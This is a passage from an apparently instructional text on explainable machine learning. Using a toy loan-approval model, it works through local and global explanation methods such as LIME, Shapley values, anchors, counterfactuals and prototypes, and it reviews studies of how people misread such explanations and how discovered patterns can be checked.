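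4. Flag the exceptions. "Approve anyone with low debt, except newcomers with a low income" is short and completely accurate. A large model will have too many exceptions to list, but the bank can run the surrogate alongside the model and mark each case where they disagree. It should also mark applicants who are unlike those in the training data, since there the model itself may be wrong, as it was about the extra bathrooms.
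5. Test the overview by forward simulation. Show it to several people like the intended reader, give them new applicants, and ask what the model will decide. Include enough unusual applicants to score them separately, and give the same test to people who haven't seen the overview.

Readers' scores should be compared with a baseline. The loan model refuses five profiles in eight, so someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 62.5% of the time. Someone who applies the rule "approve anyone with low debt" perfectly will score 87.5%. If readers of that rule average 75%, roughly half of their errors come from the rule's simplification of the model and half from misunderstanding or misapplying the rule. A better surrogate can reduce only the errors that come from simplification.

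Comparing versions by readers' scores can also lead to a different choice than comparing them by fidelity. Suppose a long overview of a larger model has 95% fidelity, but readers using it correctly predict only 70% of the model's decisions. A shorter overview with 88% fidelity is better for them if it helps them predict 80% correctly.

If the manager will also have to catch the model's mistakes, the bank needs another test. It can mix some wrong decisions in with the correct ones and count how many people notice. In the apartment experiments, the explanation that did best at forward simulation would have done badly on this test.

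## Explaining a single prediction

Our refused applicant, who has low debt, a low income and a new account, needs a local explanation. The bank could give one in four common ways. It could fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near this case, assign each feature a share of the outcome, name the facts that guarantee a refusal, or name a change that would reverse it. All four explanations can be correct and still disagree about whether debt affected the decision.

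### A straight line near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME builds a small surrogate for the neighbourhood of one case, using only the model's inputs and outputs:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains.
2. Make many altered copies, for example by deleting random words, and run the model on each.
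3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a few features and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

The fitted formula g minimises

sum over copies z of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with weight(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²)

subject to a limit on the number of features. The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends.

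A local explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For the loan model, we can use all eight profiles as the copies. Suppose each feature that differs from the applicant's multiplies a profile's weight by the same factor. The table shows how much the fitted formula adds to the output for each change to the applicant's file.

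| Weight factor per changed feature | Change to high debt | Change to high income | Change to long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all profiles count equally) | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1/4 | −0.36 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| 1/9 | −0.19 | +0.81 | +0.81 |

In the first row, debt is the main factor, and the numbers are the same as the partial dependence gaps for the whole model, but in the last row debt hardly matters. The rows differ only in the width of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. A narrow neighbourhood suits our applicant better, because they are more likely to change one thing than three.

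The formula is also slightly wrong for the applicant it is meant to explain. With a factor of 1/4, it gives 0.10 when the model's output is 0. It gives 0.74 for a high income alone and 1.38 for a high income and a long history together, although the model's output is 1 for both. Because the formula is linear, it adds the two effects and can't represent one replacing the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear, even near the case, for any linear explanation to be faithful, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits the copies. The description chosen in the first step can also leave out what the model relied on. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the image won't reveal that the colour was the reason.

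### Shares of the outcome

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here they divide the gap between this applicant's output (0) and the average approval rate (0.375) among the features.

To calculate Shapley values, we reveal the applicant's features one at a time. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes how the unrevealed features take values from randomly drawn applicants. Revealing the low debt raises the expected approval rate from 0.375 to 0.75. Revealing the low income then lowers it to 0.5, and the new account lowers it to 0. These changes depend on the order in which we reveal the features, so each feature's Shapley value is its average change over all six orders.

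| Order of revealing | Low debt | Low income | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, account | +0.375 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Debt, account, income | +0.375 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Income, debt, account | +0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Income, account, debt | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Account, debt, income | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Account, income, debt | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

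The average rate plus the three values equals the model's output, apart from rounding. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of features to reveal, so software usually estimates the values from samples.

The applicant could easily misread the two equal negative numbers as two problems that both need fixing, when fixing either one would reverse the refusal. At a bank that required low debt, a high income and a long history, the same applicant would get +0.04, −0.08 and −0.08. The signs and the ranking would be the same, but the applicant would need to make both changes.

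The values also depend on the comparison group. If we draw the random applicants only from those the model approved, the other two features get −0.5 each and low debt gets 0, because all approved applicants have low debt, as ours does. US lenders also choose a comparison group when they decide which reasons to list in a refusal notice.

### A guarantee

The sufficient reason for this refusal is low income together with a new account, because the model refuses any applicant with both, whatever their debt. To be approved, the applicant must change at least one of the two, but changing only one may not be enough. Finding the shortest sufficient reason can also take a lot of computation for a large model.

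Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, relax the guarantee. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, with two scores:

coverage = probability that a random case satisfies the rule

precision = probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as this one

The rule "low income and new account" has a coverage of 0.25 and a precision of 1. The shorter rule "low income" covers half of applicants with a precision of 0.75, equal to its local relevance. If the bank accepted a precision of 0.7, it could send the shorter rule. But the only exception to the shorter rule is a low-income applicant with low debt and a long history, a profile our applicant could reach by staying with the bank.

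Like fidelity, precision depends on who applies. If half of all low-income applicants had low debt and a long history, the precision of "low income" would fall to 0.5 without any change to the model. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) find the same dependence in their two measures of faithfulness. Consistency concerns whether cases given the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency concerns whether all cases that fit an explanation get the same prediction, even those given a different explanation.

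### A change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the answer to a search problem:

find the smallest change v such that the model's decision on x + v differs from its decision on x

Our applicant has two equally small answers, a high income and a long history. Software that returns only one of them might omit the easier one. Which answer is smallest also depends on how we measure size. Each changes one feature, but getting a raise and waiting several years are very different tasks.

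A counterfactual leaves out what has to stay the same. An applicant who is told only that a high income would have been enough might get a better job but also borrow money for a car. If they reapplied, the model would refuse them again because of their high debt.

### Checking a local explanation

Any local explanation must first be right about the case it explains. A counterfactual is the easiest to check, because the bank can enter the changed values and run the model once. To check a sufficient reason, the bank can hold the named features fixed and vary the rest. Shapley values add up to the right total by construction, so a correct total is not evidence that a reader will draw the right conclusion from them.

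The bank should also name the comparison group. "Your low debt counted in your favour" is true if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but not if they are compared with approved applicants. If a chart leaves out the group, readers can't tell which comparison it shows.

Nearly identical cases should get nearly identical explanations. If an extra euro of income changes the main reason for a refusal, the applicant can't rely on that reason when planning what to do next. Methods that use random samples can also give different explanations for the same case. Repeating the calculation will reveal this, but consistent results across runs don't show that similar applicants get similar explanations.

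Finally, the recipient needs information they can act on or contest. Unless the bank prints the income and account date it has on file next to the reasons, the recipient can't tell whether a reason like "low income" is based on wrong data.

### Why methods disagree

The four forms of explanation give debt different roles in the same refusal. Debt counts in the applicant's favour in the Shapley values. It is the largest factor in a wide LIME fit but nearly disappears from a narrow one, and it doesn't appear in the sufficient reason or the counterfactuals. None of these results is an error, but averaging them into one ranking would mix answers to different questions. Someone faced with a disagreement should first check which neighbourhood and comparison group each method used.

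Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another. The proof is machine-checked in Lean. Of the two equally accurate models described earlier, one relies on debt and the other on home ownership. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, a stable one has to be the same for both models, and a complete one has to place one feature above the other. Completeness is probably the least harmful requirement to give up, by reporting debt and home ownership as tied.

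Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. Grouping also helps when features interact. If we treat income and history as one item, "established", our applicant gets +0.19 for low debt and −0.56 for not being established. The explanation no longer misleadingly presents income and history as two equal problems, but the applicant still needs to be told what "established" means.

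### What one explanation reveals about the model

An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know how the model will treat a slightly different application. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a local explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other inputs.

They start with everything the recipient thinks the model could be, a class of functions that might be "all decision trees" or "all smooth curves". Learning the prediction rules out the functions that disagree with it. Learning the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than those that remained after the prediction alone. The measure is Rademacher complexity:

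complexity of a class = average of the largest value, over functions f in the class, of (1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class that can match any random labels has high complexity, and a class with a single function has zero complexity.

In the loan example there are 256 possible yes/no rules on three features, and 128 of them refuse our applicant. If the applicant learns that a high income would have been enough for approval, 64 rules remain. The exact Shapley values, together with the fact that all profiles are equally common, leave only one rule, so in this tiny class they identify the whole model. The definition counts this information even though no applicant would be able to extract it by looking at the values.

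For rich classes, the common methods fail:

- A gradient is the slope of the model's output at one point. If the class contains all differentiable functions, a function can have any slope there and then turn sharply, so the slope settles nothing about any other input.
- An ordinary counterfactual settles the decision at one other point. A flexible enough function can pass through that point and still do anything elsewhere.
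- Shapley values depend on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. When features are continuous, almost no other applicant shares an exact value. A deep enough decision tree can therefore treat other applicants in any way at all and still produce the required Shapley values.
- An anchor with a precision of 95% leaves 5% of the region for exceptions. A deep tree can place tiny exceptions around any sample of applicants.

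The result for Shapley values is the most surprising, because calculating them involves running the model on inputs far from the case being explained. The result holds even for additive models if each feature's graph can have unlimited jumps.

Knowing more about the model can make local explanations informative. Gradients become informative if the model's slope is limited and can't change too fast. Shapley values, imperfect anchors and ordinary counterfactuals become informative for trees of limited depth.

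The other repair is an explanation that covers a region. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because it determines the decision for everyone it covers. A counterfactual is informative if it is provably the nearest one, since every closer input must then get the original decision. According to Günther and colleagues, practical software searches for a nearby point without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. They find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for audits or high-risk uses, unless the developer shows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

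The positive results are more limited than they seem. The proof for Shapley values uses at least 2ᴷ sample points for trees of depth K, or more than a million at depth 20. An applicant may learn almost nothing from such an explanation, even if it is informative in the formal sense. Günther and colleagues say that measuring the amount of information is the obvious next step.

### Guessing from Shapley values

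*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tests a more specific use, predicting what happens when one feature changes. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients, used mostly for neural networks, adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

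For a rich class of models, using these scores to decide whether raising a feature will raise the model's output can't be guaranteed to work better than tossing a coin. The share of correct answers guaranteed for models where raising the feature raises the output, plus the share guaranteed for models where it doesn't, is at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

If a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts an apartment's price from its size alone, and the prediction is 50,000 euros above average. Size then gets a score of +50,000, but the price curve at that size could be rising, flat or falling. Whatever the slope there, changing the curve far from that size can shift the average prediction and so produce any score.

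The loan model is too simple for the theorem to apply, but it has the same problem. Our applicant's low debt scores +0.21, but the model would still refuse them if their debt were high. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that made the reverse inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure.

A worst case over all models might never arise in practice, so they also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and explained 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether a feature should go up or down, or whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

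Gradients also pass one of the theoretical tests, since they can show whether a sufficiently small change affects the output. This is consistent with Günther and colleagues, because the functions they consider can change direction just beyond any distance the gradient covers.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which question matters and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For our applicant, two runs are enough, one with a high income and one with a long history, but the applicant needs the bank to do them.

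### Does a local explanation need to describe the model?

One reply is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision and should not be used to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues answer that every practical method examines the model's behaviour at other inputs, so an explanation either does or does not carry some information about that behaviour.

The reply is still partly right. Suppose the bank mistakenly recorded our applicant's income as low. The applicant needs to know what the model would have decided with the correct figure. An ordinary counterfactual with that figure is enough to show this, even though it may count as uninformative under the formal definition because it covers only one point.

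The reply fails when the person has to change something over time, because their new application won't match the counterfactual exactly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt and that being two years older won't matter, and it may also assume that saving more than the target is safe. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee any of these assumptions, and they could all be false for an erratic model.

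Their remedy is an explanation card, which states the region where the explanation holds. In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit records, the advice on the card is to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. A card can also show that a region is too small to be useful. In the 2026 paper, they prove that, for rich classes, a counterfactual is uninformative without such a region around either itself or the original case, and that adding a region makes it informative.

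Cards for Shapley values need a different warning, because a chart of one feature's values may not show how changing that feature would change the prediction. A doctor might see that age has a Shapley value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old's heart disease prediction and zero for a 53-year-old's, and conclude that ageing would raise the younger patient's predicted risk. In one example, the values for age rise among similar patients, but the patient's own predicted risk falls with age. Changing the age also changes the Shapley values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart for age alone doesn't show that. The card adds two lines that bound how far the prediction can move as age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to predict the effect of age.

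They argue that such cards could help developers meet the AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems. After a 2026 amendment, these rules apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. A provider could also manipulate explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many queries outsiders need to detect this by pooling and comparing the explanations they receive.

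### How people over-read explanations

People draw conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) watched 40 people without technical training form beliefs about a model's general behaviour from SHAP explanations of individual predictions. They also ran an unsupervised version with 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

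In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such errors start and what corrects them. They first interviewed nine people with no machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw SHAP values, a counterfactual and ICE curves for one applicant, and used each one to answer the same four questions.

They read the explanations correctly but also drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support. Four of the nine took a negative SHAP value as a sign of which way to change the feature. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine ranked features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves, which show how the output responds to a change but not how much a feature contributed to the current score.

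Showing people more explanations didn't reliably correct these errors. People who saw all three side by side tended to stick with a favourite and treat any agreement from the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many errors uncorrected, because it never explained why people's first inferences were wrong. Asking people a question may also have suggested to them that the explanation contained an answer.

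The online experiment, with 316 participants, removed that pressure by offering the option "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw an explanation with a brief note on what it conveyed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't support an answer. For a third group, the chatbot then also supplied another explanation that could support one. Everyone took the test without the chatbot, on new applicants. The table shows how often people recognised that their explanation couldn't answer a question.

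| Help before the test | SHAP values | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to about 80% for SHAP values, so the improvement can't come only from people learning to choose "cannot tell" after hearing "this explanation can't show that" several times. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of the gain. No online group received extra explanations without a statement of limits, so the finding that extra explanations alone aren't enough is based on the nine interviews. Even with the most help, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

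People who heard only about the limits understood the SHAP explanation better than people who had just the brief note, but they rated it as less detailed.

For our applicant, a letter that follows this evidence could be short:

"We refused your application because your income is low and your account is new. We would have approved it if you had either a high income or a long history with us, as long as your debt stayed low. These reasons apply only to your result. Across all applicants, low debt matters most."

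The letter gives the sufficient reason, both counterfactuals and the condition they depend on. It then states its scope and adds a one-line overview for readers interested in other applicants. It should also give the figures that count as "high", "low" and "long". For a larger model, the bank would have to test the condition by running the model on many versions of the file, and narrow the promise until it held for all of them.

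## Finding patterns and prototypes

Unlike a refused applicant or an auditor, someone looking for patterns doesn't know what to ask before seeing an explanation. The telecom company's marketing department, for example, can't say in advance which kinds of departing customer to look for or how many kinds there are. A useful answer has to be true and new. "Most refused applicants have high debt" is true of the loan model, but it isn't new to anyone who has read the global overview.

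Mistakes in pattern discovery are hard to notice. An analyst can check a counterfactual by running the model once more, but a new pattern has no known answer to compare it with. Pattern-finding software also nearly always returns some pattern. K-means clustering, for example, sorts cases into k groups so that each case is close to its group's average. Allen and colleagues point out that it returns k groups even if the data contain none.

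### The world, the data and the model

Suppose that in the telecom company's records, many of the customers who left had called support twice in their last month. This is a pattern in the data. If the company's model predicts that customers who call twice will leave, that is a pattern in the model. If future customers who call twice also tend to leave, that is a pattern in the world.

Any of these can be true without the others. The records might come from a month with a network failure, or the model might ignore support calls and rely on contract length. The link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records was real, but it would have stopped holding as soon as hospitals acted on it.

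A method can directly support claims only about what it examined. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, distinguishes prototypes that summarise a data set, explain a finished model, or form part of a model. It is easy to slip from a claim about the data to a claim about a model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) summarises the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images, and finds that the unusual ones often have a white background. It concludes that most planes in the collection are in the sky, and that the sky is therefore important for the plane class. The method supports the first conclusion, which is about the data. If the second means that a classifier relies on the sky, it has to be tested on a classifier, for example by replacing the sky in some pictures and running the classifier again.

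### Cases that a forest treats alike

Two cases that reach the same endpoint of a decision tree have given the same answers to all the tests along the way. Proximity, a measure that Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler defined for random forests, counts how often this happens:

proximity of a and b = (number of trees in which a and b reach the same endpoint) / (number of trees)

The distance between the two cases is 1 minus their proximity.

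In a forest of two trees that each reproduce the loan model exactly, both trees test debt first and refuse anyone with high debt. For everyone else, one tree tests income and then, if income is low, history. The other tests history and then, if the account is new, income. The four high-debt profiles reach the same endpoint in both trees, so the distance between any two of them is 0. Our refused applicant never shares an endpoint with another profile, so its distance from every other profile is 1. That includes the high-debt profile with the same low income and new account, which differs from our applicant only in debt and which the forest also refuses, but for a different reason.

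Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, use this distance to choose prototypes, which here are real cases that stand for groups of similar ones. They look for the k prototypes that minimise

sum over all cases of the distance to the nearest prototype of the same class

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so their algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that reduces the sum most. Each case counts as being at distance 1 until its class has a prototype. The resulting set always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

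With one applicant of each profile, the sum starts at 8. The first prototype, a high-debt applicant, lowers it to 4. The second, the applicant with low debt, a high income and a long history, lowers it to 2. The third, our refused applicant, lowers it to 1. Refusals therefore get two prototypes before approvals get a second one. Tan and colleagues wanted to let some classes have more prototypes than others because, in problems such as a disease that affects many kinds of people, the sick are harder to summarise than the healthy.

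The user still has to choose k. A later method, A-PETE, selects the number automatically, according to *This part looks alike this* (2025).

Tan and colleagues tested the prototypes by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. On breast cancer data, 11 prototypes scored 0.92, the same as the full forest. On diabetes data, four prototypes scored 0.77 and the forest scored 0.72. This is good evidence that the prototypes captured real patterns in the data. But prototypes that are more accurate than the forest must disagree with it about some patients, so anyone who uses them to explain the forest should also report their fidelity, which is how often they agree with it.

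The most accurate prototypes may not be typical cases. For telling handwritten 4s from 9s, 163 prototypes chosen by the distance rule and 18 chosen purely for accuracy both scored 0.97. The 18 lay along the border between the two digits. On average, images were 0.61 from the nearest of these, compared with 0.23 for the prototypes chosen by distance, though some of that gap may come from there being fewer of them. The marketing department would want typical customers, but an analyst studying near misses might learn more from cases near the border.

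Two models can also produce different prototypes from the same data. Tan and colleagues adapted the distance to boosted trees, which build a prediction in steps, by giving more weight to trees that contribute more to the prediction. On the digits, the boosted trees were as accurate as the forest but grouped the images differently and had different prototypes, so these prototypes are primarily evidence about a model.

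The distance can still help find errors in the data. Tan and colleagues gave a third of the digits the wrong label, then ranked the images by how few of their ten nearest neighbours shared their label. A simulated user who corrected the images at the top of this ranking got a more accurate model than one who checked the same number of images at random or in order of the model's error.

There are reasons to be cautious about proximity. Analysts often plot it on a two-dimensional map to look for clusters and outliers, but Haddouchi and Berrado cite a textbook's warning that these maps tend to look similar whatever the data. Proximity also has several definitions. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) describes three, including GAP, which weights the training cases so that the proximities reproduce the forest's predictions. GAP is therefore the natural choice for claims about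 the model.

Prototypes can help people predict a model's outputs. Tan and colleagues asked people recruited online to guess whether a tree ensemble would classify each of several vehicles as fuel efficient, and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed two attention checks. People who saw prototypes were right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw Shapley values (one-sided p = .035). The two groups were about equally confident. The study tested forward simulation, so it doesn't show that prototypes help people discover anything. One participant came close to a discovery by working out that the model seemed to treat any vehicle with a small engine as efficient.

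### Prototypes and the cases they leave out

People who see only prototypes, or typical cases, may assume that all cases are typical. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) therefore add criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, summarises a data set and doesn't need a model.

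The method starts from a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. It then measures how far the prototypes are from representing the data, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity among the prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and all cases + average similarity among all cases

The last term is the same for any choice of prototypes. The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the case that lowers the total most. It therefore favours cases that resemble many others but not the prototypes it already has. To choose criticisms, it calculates a gap for every remaining case:

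gap for case x = average similarity of x to all cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes

The criticisms are the cases with the largest gaps, positive or negative, with a bonus for variety.

Suppose ten customers left the telecom company, six because of price, three because of poor coverage and one because of a move abroad. Let the similarity be 1 for customers who left for the same reason and 0 otherwise. If we ask for two prototypes, the method picks one customer who left over price and one who left over coverage. The customer who moved abroad has a gap of 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The other two who left over coverage each have a gap of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is larger in size, so one of them becomes the first criticism. This is a fair criticism, because customers who left over coverage are half of the prototypes but only 30% of the customers. But a marketer who assumed that criticisms are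 always rare cases would misread it.

Jitkrittum's (2017) discussion slides on the paper reproduce its results, including a pilot study with four participants. The participants had to assign a new animal photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox, after seeing examples from each group.

| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
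| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images, same number | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Four people are too few to show that criticisms help, especially with standard deviations of 20 and 41 percentage points in the first two rows. (Kim and colleagues' slides list three participants instead of four.) A NeurIPS reviewer suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well, and the pilot had no group to test this.

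*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) chooses prototypes and criticisms by altering each image in small steps designed to fool a classifier. Images that the classifier still gets right after ten steps become prototypes, and images that it gets wrong after one step become criticisms. The paper reports better results than with MMD-critic. Its criticisms describe the model by showing where it is easily fooled, whereas those of MMD-critic describe the data.

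### Prototype parts in image classifiers

Prototypes can also be part of the model. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a neural network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species.

1. The first layers divide the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers.
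2. The network compares every patch with its prototypes, ten for each species, and keeps the best match for each prototype.
3. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

If d is the distance between a prototype and the closest patch, and ε is a small constant, then

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, compared with 1.447 for a prototype of the head of a similar species, Brewer's sparrow.

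Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes every patch away from the prototypes of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can view the prototype as part of a real photograph.

The network uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so they are evidence about the model. But the reader sees only two patches and has to guess whether the network matched their colour, shape or texture. The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's judgement. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that noise and the traces left by JPEG compression can distort ProtoPNet's similarity scores. People barely notice light compression, so two patches that look the same can get very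 different scores. A developer who thinks a prototype stands for a striped wing can test this by removing the stripes from a picture and seeing whether the score falls.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks at classifying birds and cars. It did much worse on skin lesions. In *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, Santiago, Correia and colleagues (2023) tested it on a collection of 25,331 images in eight classes. With one standard network design, its balanced accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 73.1% for the same design without prototypes.

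Santiago and colleagues point to the rare classes as one cause. Most training images show common lesions, so training keeps pushing the prototypes for rare lesions away from those images and seldom pulls them towards the right ones. In their version, each prototype moves towards the centre of a cluster within its class, and the network also compares whole images. This version matched the 73.1%. They could also remove about 35% of the prototypes with only a small loss of accuracy. Several prototypes often had the same training image as their nearest neighbour, so there may be fewer distinct patterns than prototypes. They left testing the prototypes with doctors for future work.

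### Grouping cases by their explanations

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposes clustering cases by the reasons for their predictions. The analyst calculates the Shapley values for every case and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those values instead of the features. All the values are in the units of the prediction, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many euros of income are equivalent to a year of history. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes this practical for large data sets with a fast method for calculating exact Shapley values for tree models.

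The loan model refuses five profiles, and these are their Shapley values:

| Refused profile | Debt | Income | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, high income, long history | −0.46 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| High debt, high income, new account | −0.42 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| High debt, low income, long history | −0.42 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| High debt, low income, new account | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Low debt, low income, new account | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

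The output is the same in every row, but debt counts against the first four profiles and in favour of the last, our applicant. If we use k-means to sort the rows into two groups by their Shapley values, it puts the high-debt profiles in one group and our applicant in the other. If we sort them by their features instead, there are three equally good ways to split them in two, and all three put our applicant with the high-debt profile in the fourth row.

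The bank could use this result. People in the first group can't get a loan unless they reduce their debt, while people like our applicant need a raise or more time with the bank. But if we ask for three groups, the fourth row gets a group of its own, even though the model refuses everyone with high debt. The extra group reflects the size of the Shapley values and isn't a third reason for refusal.

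In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach to expose a flaw in an image classifier that accurately recognised horses and other objects in a standard collection of photographs. For each horse photograph, the researchers made a heatmap, a local explanation that highlights the pixels that counted towards "horse". They then shrank the heatmaps to a common size and grouped similar ones.

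In some groups the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but in others they highlighted a corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, and the classifier had learned to use it. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. They named such models after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

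As in the asthma case, testing for accuracy couldn't have exposed the problem, because the test photographs had the same tags. Someone who saw a single odd heatmap might have dismissed it as a fluke, but the groups showed that it was common. (Researchers also look for patterns in a neural network's internal features, which may reveal groups that no heatmap shows.)

### Checking a pattern

Allen and colleagues demonstrate two checks for groups found by clustering. The first uses held-out data: they cluster 70% of the cases, train a classifier to predict which group a case belongs to, then cluster the other 30% separately and see whether the new groups match the classifier's predictions. The second tests stability by repeating the clustering on many random subsets and recording how often each pair of cases ends up in the same group.

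Allen and colleagues tried both checks on 841 book chapters by four authors, described by how often 69 common words appeared, and on 761 patients with five types of tumour, described by the activity of 13,244 genes. The four groups of chapters passed both checks, but two of the five groups of patients were hard to tell apart in both checks. They recommend combining the checks by splitting the data many times and recording both the groups and the prediction errors.

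It is less clear what to predict when the discovery is a set of prototypes. One option, which Tan and colleagues use, is to report each prototype's coverage (the share of new cases for which it is the nearest prototype) and the share of those cases that have the same class as the prototype. The same two measures can be reported for if-then rules used as patterns.

Groups can be stable across samples and easy to predict in held-out data even when the data have no natural groups. Suppose a bank's customers have incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 euros. K-means with two groups will split them near 50,000 in almost every large sample, and a classifier will predict the groups very well in held-out data. But there is no gap at 50,000, and customers just above and below it have nearly the same income. To catch this, the analyst can run the same procedure on artificial data without groups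 and check whether the real data give better scores.

The example also shows why a significance test can mislead. The two groups have average incomes of about 25,000 and 75,000 euros. That difference would be highly significant in any standard test, but the algorithm created it by splitting the customers on income. The test should use a variable that wasn't used to form the groups, such as whether the customers later repaid a loan.

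Searching through many patterns also produces false discoveries. If an analyst tests 1,000 patterns that are all false, about 50 will pass at the usual 5% level. A common remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false patterns among those reported. Allen and colleagues describe one way to do this for features, which is to add fake copies called knockoffs. These are correlated with one another in the same way as the real features but have no connection to the outcome. If a method selects almost as many knockoffs as real features, most of its discoveries are probably false. Making good knockoffs requires knowing, at least approximately, the distribution of the real features.

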